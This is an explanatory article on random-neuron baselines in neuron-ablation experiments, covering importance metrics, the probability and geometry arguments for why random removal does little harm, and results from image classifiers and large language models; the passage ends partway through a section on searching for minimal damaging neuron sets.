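# Random-neuron baselines: what they show about neuron importance, and what they leave open

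## Neurons, interventions and importance scores

A random-neuron baseline is a control in experiments that look for the important parts of a neural network. Researchers switch off a set of neurons that they expect to matter, measure how much worse the network performs, and then repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, the two results can differ greatly. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched off 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 0.713 to zero. With 90 random neurons switched off instead, it scored 0.706.

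The design is older than language models. Neuroscientists compare lesions at a chosen site with random lesions, and *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) cites that practice as the model for its own random control. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) recall that early neural network researchers disabled nodes at random to demonstrate graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance like that seen in damaged brains. Those experiments studied the effects of random removal itself, whereas a random-neuron baseline uses random removal as a comparison for some other removal.

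### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that read the stream and add something to it. The attention block brings in information from other tokens; the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward" block) works on one token at a time. Following McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, one can write the stream after layer $l$ as a sum:

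$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $a^l$ is the attention output and $f^l$ the MLP output.

Inside the MLP block sit thousands of hidden units, and these are what many researchers mean by neurons. Neuron $k$ has an input vector $u_k$ and an output vector $v_k$, which stay the same once training ends. It takes the dot product of $u_k$ with the vector $h$ that enters the block and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. The single number that comes out is the neuron's activation, $m_k$, and it scales the output vector. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, set out the block's output in this form:

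$$m_k = \sigma(u_k \cdot h), \qquad f = \sum_k m_k v_k$$

A neuron always writes along the same line, and only the amount changes from token to token. If $m_k$ is 2, the neuron adds $2v_k$ to the stream, and if $m_k$ is 0, it adds nothing. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats $u_k$ and $v_k$ as a small memory, in which $u_k$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and $v_k$ is the stored value. It conjectures that $v_k$ represents the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum with bias terms, one of which is a constant vector that stays the same even if the neurons are changed.

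Zeroing a neuron means setting $m_k = 0$ for every token or, as Kavuri and his co-authors do, overwriting $v_k$ with zeros. Either way, the term $m_k v_k$ drops out of the sum, and later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream. On a token where the neuron was already inactive, zeroing it doesn't directly change the block's output, but later attention blocks can still bring in changes from earlier tokens where the neuron was active.

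Researchers apply the word "neuron" to different parts of a network, though it generally means a scalar unit, one that takes a single numerical value at a time. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, use it for each dimension of the hidden state in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Ji and colleagues use it for every row or column of every projection matrix, including those in attention, and so count 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model without defining the unit. Their reported rates imply roughly 226 million neurons for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 180 times Ji and colleagues' count for a model of the same size. A figure such as "0.007% of all neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing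 which unit the researchers counted.

### Removal as an intervention

Ablation, or removal, replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed or uninformative value while the network runs. The usual value is zero, though some researchers use an average or a value from another text, and the choice can alter the result. Written with the "do" notation of causal inference, which marks a variable that the experimenter sets by hand, the effect of removing a set $S$ is

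$$D(S) = L(\mathrm{do}(m_S = 0)) - L$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Any other measure of performance can take its place.

Zeroing a neuron and running the same text again gives causal evidence, even without a random baseline. Millière and Buckner explain the interventionist account in philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. Zeroing the neuron is the only change the experimenter makes, so any difference in the output comes from it. A correlation between a neuron's activation and, say, the presence of a verb isn't causal evidence of this kind, because it may hold even if no later layer uses the neuron.

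$D(S)$ measures the total effect of an intervention, including any changes it causes later in the network. McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model and found cases in which a later attention layer increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the disabled one. Because of this self-repair, $S$ can contribute a lot in the undamaged network even when $D(S)$ is small.

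### Scores that rank neurons

An importance metric gives each neuron a score meant to predict how much the network depends on it. Most metrics fall into five families.

| Family | Score of neuron $k$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert m_k(t)\rvert$ | Running the network on $T$ tokens |
| Weight norm | $\lVert v_k\rVert$ | The weights alone |
| Gradient or attribution | $\lvert m_k\,\partial L/\partial m_k\rvert$ | One forward and one backward pass |
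| Probe weight | $\lvert\theta_k\rvert$ | Labelled examples and a separate classifier |
| Measured ablation effect | $L(\mathrm{do}(m_k=0)) - L$ | An extra run for every neuron |

The last row is the most direct measure, but it requires a separate run for every neuron on every text. The others are substitutes that need less computation. A gradient is the slope of the loss as the activation changes, so multiplying it by $m_k$ estimates how the loss would change if the activation went to zero. The estimate is good when the activation is small or the slope is steady, but it can be badly off for neurons with huge activations, which some of these experiments find. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* combines activation and gradient magnitudes in one score and relates it to criteria for pruning, which is shrinking networks by deleting parts.

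Probe weights come from a different kind of study. Dalvi and colleagues recorded a translation model's activations on each word, trained a simple linear classifier (the probe) on them to predict a property such as part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of the probe's weights. The probe is separate from the model, so a large weight shows that a neuron carries information about the property but, as Millière and Buckner stress, not that the model uses it.

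Some scores fit none of the rows. Qin and colleagues add random noise to the input 100 times and rank neurons by how much their activations change on average. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks neurons by how densely they connect to other neurons. Other scores belong to a family but take a shortcut. *NEAT*, for example, zeroes one neuron at a time but sends the altered output straight to the model's final prediction step, skipping the layers in between, so its score cannot reflect self-repair.

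These scores differ, sometimes greatly, in which neurons they rank as important. Kavuri and colleagues zeroed the top ten neurons by each of several metrics in GPT-2 large and measured the probability the model gave to the correct last word of ten hateful sentences. The mean probability was still 0.987 after they zeroed the top ten by weight norm, but it fell to 0.007 with the top ten by activation size and to about 0.000005 with their own selection. The sample is small and the comparison included no random sets of neurons, but it is enough to show that a high score is only a prediction, which has to be tested by removing the neurons.

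### The rank-and-remove test

In the standard test, researchers score all neurons, remove the $k$ highest-scoring ones, and measure performance. Then they restore those neurons, remove $k$ neurons drawn at random, and measure again, preferably for many draws. The random-neuron baseline is the effect of removing these random sets.

A random-neuron baseline shows whether ablating chosen neurons does more damage than ablating the same number at random. Removing any $k$ neurons may do some damage, ranging from none to a great deal. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, disabling a random 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while disabling 1% chosen by activation or by connectivity lowered it by at least 20 points. In *Soft Reasoning* (2025), masking a chosen 5% of all neurons lowered accuracy from 62.14%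 to 13.27%, or almost 49 points. Masking equally many random neurons lowered it to 41.89%, so almost any removal of that size does about 20 points of damage. Reporting only the result for the chosen neurons would have overstated how special they are.

Random sets differ in their effects, so a single set is a weak baseline. The spread of effects over many random sets is the null distribution, and the chosen set's effect should be judged by where it falls in that spread. An average alone can hide the spread. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random neurons in one type of MLP matrix in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 100 times over, and tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). The undamaged model had a perplexity of 17.9. The random sets averaged 112.8 with a standard deviation of 191.4, which is only possible if a few sets did enormous damage and most did much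 less. A researcher who drew only ten sets might have got none of the most damaging ones, or two, and could claim at most that the chosen set did more harm than all ten.

The pool from which random neurons are drawn also matters, because neurons from the whole network may differ from the chosen set in layer, module or activation size. A matched control is a random set that shares such a property with the chosen set. Dalvi and colleagues use another comparison, removing neurons from the bottom of the ranking instead of at random. This tests whether the ranking orders neurons sensibly, but it makes the top set look better than a random control would, because the bottom neurons in a good ranking should be the least harmful to remove.

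*Structured removal* means removing a set of neurons chosen by a rule, such as the top of a ranking. It can be confused with *structured pruning*, a term from work on compressing networks, where "structured" means that whole neurons, attention heads or layers are removed rather than scattered single weights. Deleting a thousand random neurons would be structured pruning in that sense but not structured removal. The aims are also opposite, since engineers who prune a network cut the lowest-ranked parts and hope that the network's behavior doesn't change.

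### What "robust" refers to

"Robust to random perturbations" can describe three different findings. The one that matters most for random baselines is that disturbing random neurons barely changes measured performance, as in Llama's 0.706 against 0.713.

"Robust" often describes the ranking as well. Qin and colleagues call their method robust because it picks out the same critical neurons from any input text longer than about ten tokens, in five languages. Ji and colleagues repeated their selection with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model. These results suggest that the measurement is reliable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking by weight norm gives the same result for every prompt, yet in the *NEAT* comparison, intervening on the neurons it chose did the least harm.

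Robustness can also mean that a network tolerates small errors everywhere at once, as opposed to complete removal in a few places. Rounding is the mildest case. Qin and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at three levels of numerical precision and got perplexities of 17.920, 17.922 and 17.921. With four critical neurons zeroed, perplexity was about 1.59 million at each level. A network's tolerance of one kind of disturbance therefore seems to be poor evidence of its tolerance of another.

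### Five claims about a set of neurons

"These neurons cause the behaviour" can stand for at least five claims, which ask for more evidence roughly in the order below.

The most modest claim about a set of neurons is that it *has an effect*, meaning that removing it changes the outcome. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) zeroes neurons that recur across separately trained models and finds that this changes the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another).

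An effect is *specific* if the removal harms the target ability more than other abilities. When Kavuri and colleagues switched off 11 "male" neurons in GPT-2 large, its accuracy at identifying gender in short biographies fell from 98.37% to 5.00% for men and rose from 95.08% to 99.21% for women. The effect looks very specific, but the test allowed only two answers, so the same result would appear if the removal pushed every answer toward feminine words.

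A set of neurons is *necessary* for an ability if the model loses the ability without it and nothing else in the network makes up for the loss. The neurons that Ji and colleagues removed seem to be necessary, since the model then scored zero in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems. Because the model failed in all four areas, the neurons are not specific to any one of them. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam would score above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers, and the result cannot show whether it lost its knowledge or only the ability to express it. Necessity and specificity are separate quantities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures both for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that supposedly carry out a task. For one way of finding neuron-level circuits, replacing activations with their mean instead of zero left necessity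 unchanged at 0.49 but widened the specificity gap from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

To test *sufficiency*, researchers instead keep the set, remove all the other neurons, and check whether the ability remains. Dalvi and colleagues did this to their classifier by keeping only the top-ranked neurons and zeroing the others. If accuracy stays high, the kept neurons suffice for a classifier to recognise a verb. A much harder test is whether the translation model could translate a verb with only those neurons.

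The claim that needs the most evidence is that the set *carries out a stated mechanism*. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that deactivate attention heads and others that change the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Claiming that a neuron deactivates a head requires evidence for every step: that the neuron's output vector points in a direction the head reads, that a higher activation makes the head attend to less, and that the change in the final prediction passes through that head rather than another route.

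## Theory: why random removal does little harm and chosen removal can do much

Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives about $10^{410}$ different sets of 90 neurons, each with its own ablation effect $D(S)$. A random-neuron baseline estimates the average of those effects, while an importance ranking is used to find sets near the maximum. The average can be close to zero even when the maximum is very large, so the two results don't conflict. In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, a review of work on power grids, food webs and other networks, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) treat mean impact and maximum impact as separate measures of robustness. They trace many apparent contradictions in that field to researchers not stating which system, property, disturbances or measure they meant.

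Four properties of a network could create a gap between the average harm from removing neurons and the maximum. Only a few neurons may matter, most directions of disturbance may be harmless, the outputs of chosen neurons may reinforce one another, or other neurons may compensate for the missing ones. Each explanation has its own assumptions, and several may hold in the same network.

### Rare critical neurons

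Suppose that $c$ of a network's $N$ neurons are critical, in the sense that removing any one of them does visible damage, and that the network can spare the others. A random set of $k$ neurons contains $kc/N$ critical ones on average. When that number is well below one, it is also roughly the probability that the set contains any:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} \approx 1 - \exp(-kc/N) \approx \frac{kc}{N}$$

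Ji and colleagues removed a set of 90 neurons. With $c = k = 90$ and $N$ = 1,245,184, the probability of hitting at least one critical neuron is about 0.65% per draw and about 6% over ten draws. A researcher would need about 460 draws for a 95% chance of hitting one.

Random draws are even less informative if the damage appears only when several critical neurons are removed together. A random set of 90 contains two or more of them about once in 48,000 draws, and three or more about once in 23 million. If the damage requires half of the 90, no feasible number of random draws will show it.

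For the same reason, removing a few random sets without harm is weak evidence about how many critical neurons exist. If 4,100 neurons were critical, about 45 times as many as in the removed set, a random set of 90 would include at least one of them about 26% of the time. Ten such sets would all miss them in about 5% of experiments.

The calculation depends on the size of the sets and of the pool they are drawn from. If researchers remove 5% of all neurons, the chance that 90 critical ones all survive is about 1%, so random removal on that scale should do damage if losing a single critical neuron is enough to cause it. The 20-point loss from random masking in *Soft Reasoning* fits this, although it has other possible causes. If all 90 were among the 14,336 hidden units of one MLP block, and the random sets came from that block too, the chance that a set includes at least one of them would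 rise from 0.65% to about 43%. If critical neurons are rare, the null distribution should also be lopsided, with most draws doing almost nothing and a few doing great harm. The results from Qin and colleagues' 100 random sets fit this pattern, with a standard deviation well above the mean.

The weak point is the division into critical and dispensable neurons, since importance probably comes in degrees. Some evidence suggests that importance is very uneven. *HessFormer* (2025) cites work by Dettmers and colleagues on language models above six billion parameters, in which a handful of hidden-state dimensions reach values up to 20 times larger than typical activations. But these are dimensions of the vector passed between layers, and many neurons contribute to each one. A few dimensions could therefore be critical even if no small group of neurons is.

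### Most directions are nearly harmless

A gap can also arise in a network without any special neurons, because a disturbance of fixed length does far more harm in some directions than in others. Take the residual stream $h$ at some layer, a vector of $d$ numbers, and add a small disturbance $\delta$. To second order, the loss changes by

$$L(h+\delta) - L(h) \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

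Here $g$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each dimension. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of all $d$.

The disturbance is $\delta = \varepsilon v$, where $\varepsilon$ is its length and $v$ is a unit vector. The first-order term is largest when $v$ points along the gradient, where it equals $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. For a random $v$, the squared components along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so each averages $1/d$, and the component along the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The first-order effect of a random disturbance is therefore about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. This effect lowers the loss as often as it raises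 it, so it averages to zero over many draws.

The second-order term doesn't average out the same way. For random vectors $v$ of length one, the average of $vv^{\top}$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$, so the average of $v^{\top}Hv$ is $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$, the mean curvature. A random disturbance thus has an expected second-order effect of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2d$, compared with $\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}/2$ in the most curved direction. Researchers also use this kind of identity in reverse to estimate a trace they can't compute directly. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), for example, multiplies the Hessian by vectors of random plus and minus ones to do this.

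The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has $d$ = 4,096 dimensions, so $\sqrt{d}$ = 64. The table gives the size of each term for that width. The second-order rows show the average over random directions and differ only in the assumed eigenvalues.

| Term | Random direction | Worst direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/64$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ | 64 |
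| Second order, one eigenvalue $\lambda$, the rest zero | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/8192$ | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/2$ | 4,096 |
| Second order, ten eigenvalues $\lambda$, the rest zero | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/819$ | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/2$ | 410 |
| Second order, all eigenvalues $\lambda$ | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/2$ | $\varepsilon^2\lambda/2$ | 1 |

The first-order ratio follows from geometry alone, but the second-order ratio depends on how uneven the curvature is. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) cites earlier findings that training turns a nearly uniform set of eigenvalues into one with a few large values and most near zero. That would put trained networks near the upper rows of the table, but those findings are about the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, and its curvature with respect to activations may differ.

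The same square root appears in how long a disturbance must be to change a classifier's answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that for a linear image classifier, a random disturbance must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest one that changes the answer. A linear classifier's boundary between two labels is flat, and a random step of length $t$ moves only about $t/\sqrt{d}$ toward it. The paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve little.

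Fawzi and colleagues also analysed an intermediate case, in which an attacker picks the worst direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the disturbance needs to be only ten times the minimum, however large $d$ is. They checked the formula on four combinations of network and image collection, with 1,000 images for each, and the average required length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. A limited choice of directions is therefore enough for an importance ranking to do far more harm than a random draw, even if it doesn't find the worst direction.

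Language models show the same contrast when their weights are changed. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and a Mistral model along random directions and along the worst direction they could find, using steps of the same length. Along random directions, scores in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction, the scores had already collapsed at the smallest step. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the safety test, the researchers concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01.

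The flat region depends on the measure, however. Chen and colleagues found it in benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong, whereas measures based on likelihood changed smoothly. A disturbance can make a model less sure of a correct answer without changing its score. Random disturbances may therefore seem harmless partly because benchmarks only record whether answers are correct.

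Comparisons between random and chosen changes to a model's activations can also depend on whether one looks at individual tokens or the character of the text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports adding a vector to the activations of GPT-2-XL to make its text angrier. A random vector of the same length changed the output tokens more than the anger vector did, but it didn't noticeably change the kind of text the model produced. A random vector about ten times as long did change the kind of text.

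### Outputs that add up

Chosen neurons may also do more damage together because they push the residual stream in the same direction. Removing a set $S$ from one MLP block changes the block's output by $-\sum_{k\in S} m_k v_k$. Suppose for simplicity that each of $k$ removed contributions has length one and that the average cosine between pairs of them is $\rho$. The length of their sum is then

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i v_i \Big\rVert = \sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

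If all the contributions point the same way, $\rho$ is 1 and the sum has length $k$. If they are unrelated, $\rho$ is near 0 and the length is about $\sqrt{k}$. For 90 neurons, these lengths are 90 and about 9.5. Even weak agreement makes the sum much longer than 9.5, with a length of about 30 when $\rho = 0.1$.

This effect multiplies with the effect of direction. A set of $k$ contributions that all point along the gradient has a first-order effect of $k\lVert g\rVert$, while a set pointing in unrelated random directions has one of about $\sqrt{k}\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{kd}$, or about 607 for 90 neurons in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Geometry alone allows a gap this large, though real rankings are unlikely to come close to it.

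The sum applies only to neurons that are active on the same token, and it treats them as members of one block. Neurons in different layers write to the same residual stream, but the layers between them transform the earlier contributions before the later ones are added. Contributions can also oppose each other, so a ranking based only on activation size may select two neurons that cancel. Removing both would then do less harm than removing either one alone.

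The square-root rule for random sets fails for large sets if the neurons' effects are even slightly aligned. With $\rho = 0.01$, the summed length for 90 neurons is 13, close to the 9.5 for unrelated neurons. For 10,000 neurons it is about 1,005, ten times what the rule predicts. The alignment starts to dominate once $k$ exceeds roughly $1/\rho$. So if removing 90 random neurons does no harm, that gives little reason to expect the same of removing 10,000.

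### Redundancy

A network may also tolerate a loss because other neurons perform the same function as the removed ones. Suppose an ability depends on $r$ interchangeable neurons and survives as long as one of them remains. If a researcher removes a random fraction $q$ of all neurons, the chance of losing all $r$ is about $q^r$. With three such neurons and 5% of the network's neurons removed, that is about one in 8,000, but deliberately removing those three destroys the ability every time. Removing only one of them would have no effect, so a metric based on separate ablations would rank all three at the bottom.

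A network that can do without many of its parts doesn't necessarily have backups for the rest. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) trained a small network to read handwritten digits and deleted the weights with the smallest predicted effect on its error. The network had 2,578 adjustable weights, and after retraining it worked almost as well without 1,500 of them. When they deleted weights at random instead, the results were too bad to plot on the same scale.

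So random removal isn't harmless in every neural network. In this one, each adjustable weight controlled about 40 connections on average, which may be why random deletions did so much harm. The retraining also matters because it let the remaining weights adjust to the deletions, whereas an ablated network's weights stay fixed. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed is a more limited kind of compensation that happens without any change to the weights.

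Dropout, a common training method, should encourage redundancy. It sets a random selection of activations to zero at every training step, so the network has to make its predictions with a different part missing each time. Training then minimises the average loss over random removals, which is close to what a random-neuron baseline measures. A network trained this way should therefore perform well on the baseline.

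Dropout hardly protects a network against losing a particular set of neurons. If each neuron is dropped with probability 0.1, ten given neurons are all dropped in only one of every ten billion draws on average, which is too rare for training to prepare the network for their loss. Many developers now pretrain language models without dropout, and transformers that do use it often apply it to a block's output rather than to its hidden neurons. Dropout can therefore explain why some networks tolerate random removal, but not why current language models generally do.

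### Zeroing is neither small nor random in direction

The second-order expansion holds only near the undisturbed network, and zeroing a neuron can be a large change. Suppose an ability equals the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two activations, both equal to 1. The sum is then 2, so small changes to either activation have no effect, every derivative is zero, and the expansion predicts that no removal will matter. Zeroing $a$ or $b$ alone does leave the ability unchanged, but zeroing both takes it from 1 to 0.

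In work on pruning, Le Cun and colleagues predicted how deleting weights would affect a real network's error. They assumed that the network was at a minimum of its error, so that the gradient was zero; that third-order and higher terms were negligible; and that the effects of separate deletions added up. Their predictions agreed well with the measured error up to about 800 deleted weights, roughly 30% of the total, but increasingly underestimated it beyond that. The researchers attributed this to larger deleted weights, for which the higher-order terms matter, and to the cross terms between weights that they had left out.

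Later work supports both explanations. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) pruned small image classifiers in 1 to 140 rounds, recomputing the scores before each round. Using more rounds, and so smaller steps, greatly reduced the change in loss. With a single round and no limit on step size, the Optimal Brain Damage criterion diverged with all five random seeds. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* had already criticised the assumption that the cross terms are zero. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) computed curvature in language models with up to 100 billion parameters and tested a milder simplification, which keeps the cross terms within blocks of weights and drops those between blocks. Even this simplification could produce errors as large as the quantity it was meant to approximate.

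These failures affect importance metrics because many gradient scores are the first term of the same expansion. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) found that scores from the expansion failed when a group of weights was deleted at once, and that ranking by weight size worked better. Laurent and colleagues found the opposite when they deleted weights in many small steps. A rank-and-remove test zeroes all $k$ neurons in one step, often including those with the largest activations, for which gradient scores are least reliable. If removing the top neurons by such a score does no more harm than removing random ones, the network may still contain a small critical set that the score failed to identify.

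Removing a random set of neurons also doesn't push the residual stream in a random direction, because each neuron can only write along its own output vector. Averaged over many draws, removing $k$ of the $n$ neurons in an MLP block changes the block's output $f$ by exactly $-(k/n)f$. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons therefore shrinks the output by 1% on average and adds some scatter, whereas random noise adds only scatter.

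Networks seem to respond more to the directions in which their activations normally vary. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, the loss changed significantly more steeply along differences between real activations than along random directions. This held even when the random directions had the same covariance (pattern of variation across dimensions) as real activations. Neurons' output vectors probably lie closer to these sensitive directions than random noise does, so the factor of 64 may overstate how harmless it is to remove random neurons.

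Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a second-order description is adequate. In an early layer, they turned the residual stream toward a given direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far they could turn it before activations near the end of the network changed by a set amount. Their candidate features were directions such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she". If the response were purely second-order, turning toward an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would reach that amount of change just as soon as turning toward either one alone.

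In six language models, a disturbance along a mixture of candidate features had to be slightly larger than one along a single feature to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described the response with an exponent $p$, which is 2 in the second-order case, and measured about 2.3 for these features and about 2 for random directions. With two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that the mixture needs a disturbance about 5% larger. They interpret the difference between features and random directions as a sign that networks suppress small errors unless the errors line up with a feature. The 5% difference is small, but it fits the general picture that random disturbances partly cancel out while structured ones do not.

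### Random failure and targeted attack in other networks

A well-known result in network science resembles the contrast between removing random neurons and removing chosen ones. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same degree, or number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. In *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, Albert and Barabási class the World Wide Web, the Internet and metabolic networks as scale-free.

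Albert and colleagues removed nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% left the average unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the homogeneous network, paths grew steadily longer, with no substantial difference between removing random nodes and removing the best connected. Real data showed the scale-free pattern. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% had no effect on path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

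Removing 500 of the 10,000 nodes at random in this experiment took out about 25 of the 500 best-connected nodes, or hubs, and the scale-free network tolerated their loss. It was vulnerable only when a large share of the hubs were removed together, so the result is closer to a case where damage requires losing many critical parts at once than to one where losing a single part is enough.

The degree-based explanation doesn't carry over to a trained network. Every hidden neuron in an ordinary MLP block reads all $d$ dimensions of the residual stream and writes to all $d$, so all hidden neurons have the same number of links. In degree, the block resembles the homogeneous network, for which Albert and colleagues found no substantial gap between random and targeted removal. If ablation experiments find such a gap in an MLP block, it has to come from connection strengths and activations, which degree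 doesn't measure. Path length has no obvious counterpart either, because zeroing hidden neurons doesn't change the number of layers between input and output.

The analogy is incomplete even for brains. In *Simulation of Robustness against Lesions of Cortical Networks*, Kaiser, Martin and colleagues (2007) deleted areas from maps of the connections between 66 regions of the macaque cortex and 56 of the cat's. Deleting areas at random lengthened the paths between the remaining areas slowly, while deleting the most connected areas lengthened them sharply, much as in scale-free networks of the same size. But the simulation didn't model behavior, so it couldn't show which abilities an animal would lose. Its units were also whole brain areas, each containing many neurons.

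Other network research gives reason to doubt that the pattern of links determines robustness in general. Schwarze and colleagues cite one study in which food webs with denser links withstood the loss of species better, and another in which denser networks of mutually beneficial species withstood it worse. The closest test for language models is in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. Removing the most densely connected neurons did great damage there, but so did removing the most active ones, so the experiment doesn't show that connectivity made the densely connected neurons important.

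## Experiments that remove neurons in order of importance and at random

An ablation curve shows how a network's performance falls as researchers remove more of its neurons. Comparing a curve for removal in order of importance with one for removal in random order is more informative than removing one set of top-ranked neurons, because the gap between the curves can widen, close or reverse as researchers remove more neurons.

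### Image classifiers and differences between layers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) drew such curves for image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, were more sensitive to losing neurons than networks that generalised well to new images. The researchers also measured each neuron's class selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to others. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without the neuron, so a neuron that responds only to cats is not necessarily more important than one that responds to many classes.

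Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, attributed part of this weak link to differences between layers. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, clothing and objects in photographs, and averaged each curve over 35 to 50 networks. One of their scores, mutual information, measures how much information a neuron's output contains about the image's class.

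When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random. The extra harm was slight in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. When neurons were ranked within a single layer, the result generally reversed, with removal of low-scoring neurons doing less harm than random removal and removal of high-scoring neurons doing more.

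Both results follow from how the layers differ. First-layer neurons detect general features that reveal little about the class on their own, but the second layer depends on them. Second-layer neurons have high scores, but many are redundant. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons across the whole network therefore emptied the first layer. Amjad and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Their within-layer result was less clear in networks with batch normalisation or a sigmoid activation function, so it doesn't hold generally.

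A baseline drawn at random from the whole network has the same weakness if nearly all the neurons selected by the ranking come from one layer.

### Removing the least important neurons first

Removing neurons from the top of the ranking down tests whether the network needs them, and working from the bottom up tests whether the neurons that remain are enough. In one layer of the photograph networks, about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others had a negligible effect, so both tests picked out the same neurons.

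In the next layer, which had 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, but keeping 100 of those was enough to preserve full accuracy. The difference suggests that many of the 250 could substitute for one another, and neither number alone describes how many neurons the layer "uses".

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by probe weight and found that removing the top neurons harmed the tagging of words by part of speech and meaning more than removing the bottom ones. Without a random curve, we can't tell from that gap how much better than chance the ranking is. In some layers of the image classifiers, removing neurons at random had nearly the same effect as removing them in either ranked order, so the scores had little value there.

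### Searching for the smallest damaging set

For language models, Qin and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons whose removal would make a model collapse. They ranked neurons by their sensitivity to input noise, using a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. With $x$ for the vectors that enter the model, $\epsilon_i$ for the random noise and $A_s$ for the activation of neuron $s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big\lvert A_s(x) - A_s(x + 5\epsilon_i)\big\rvert$$

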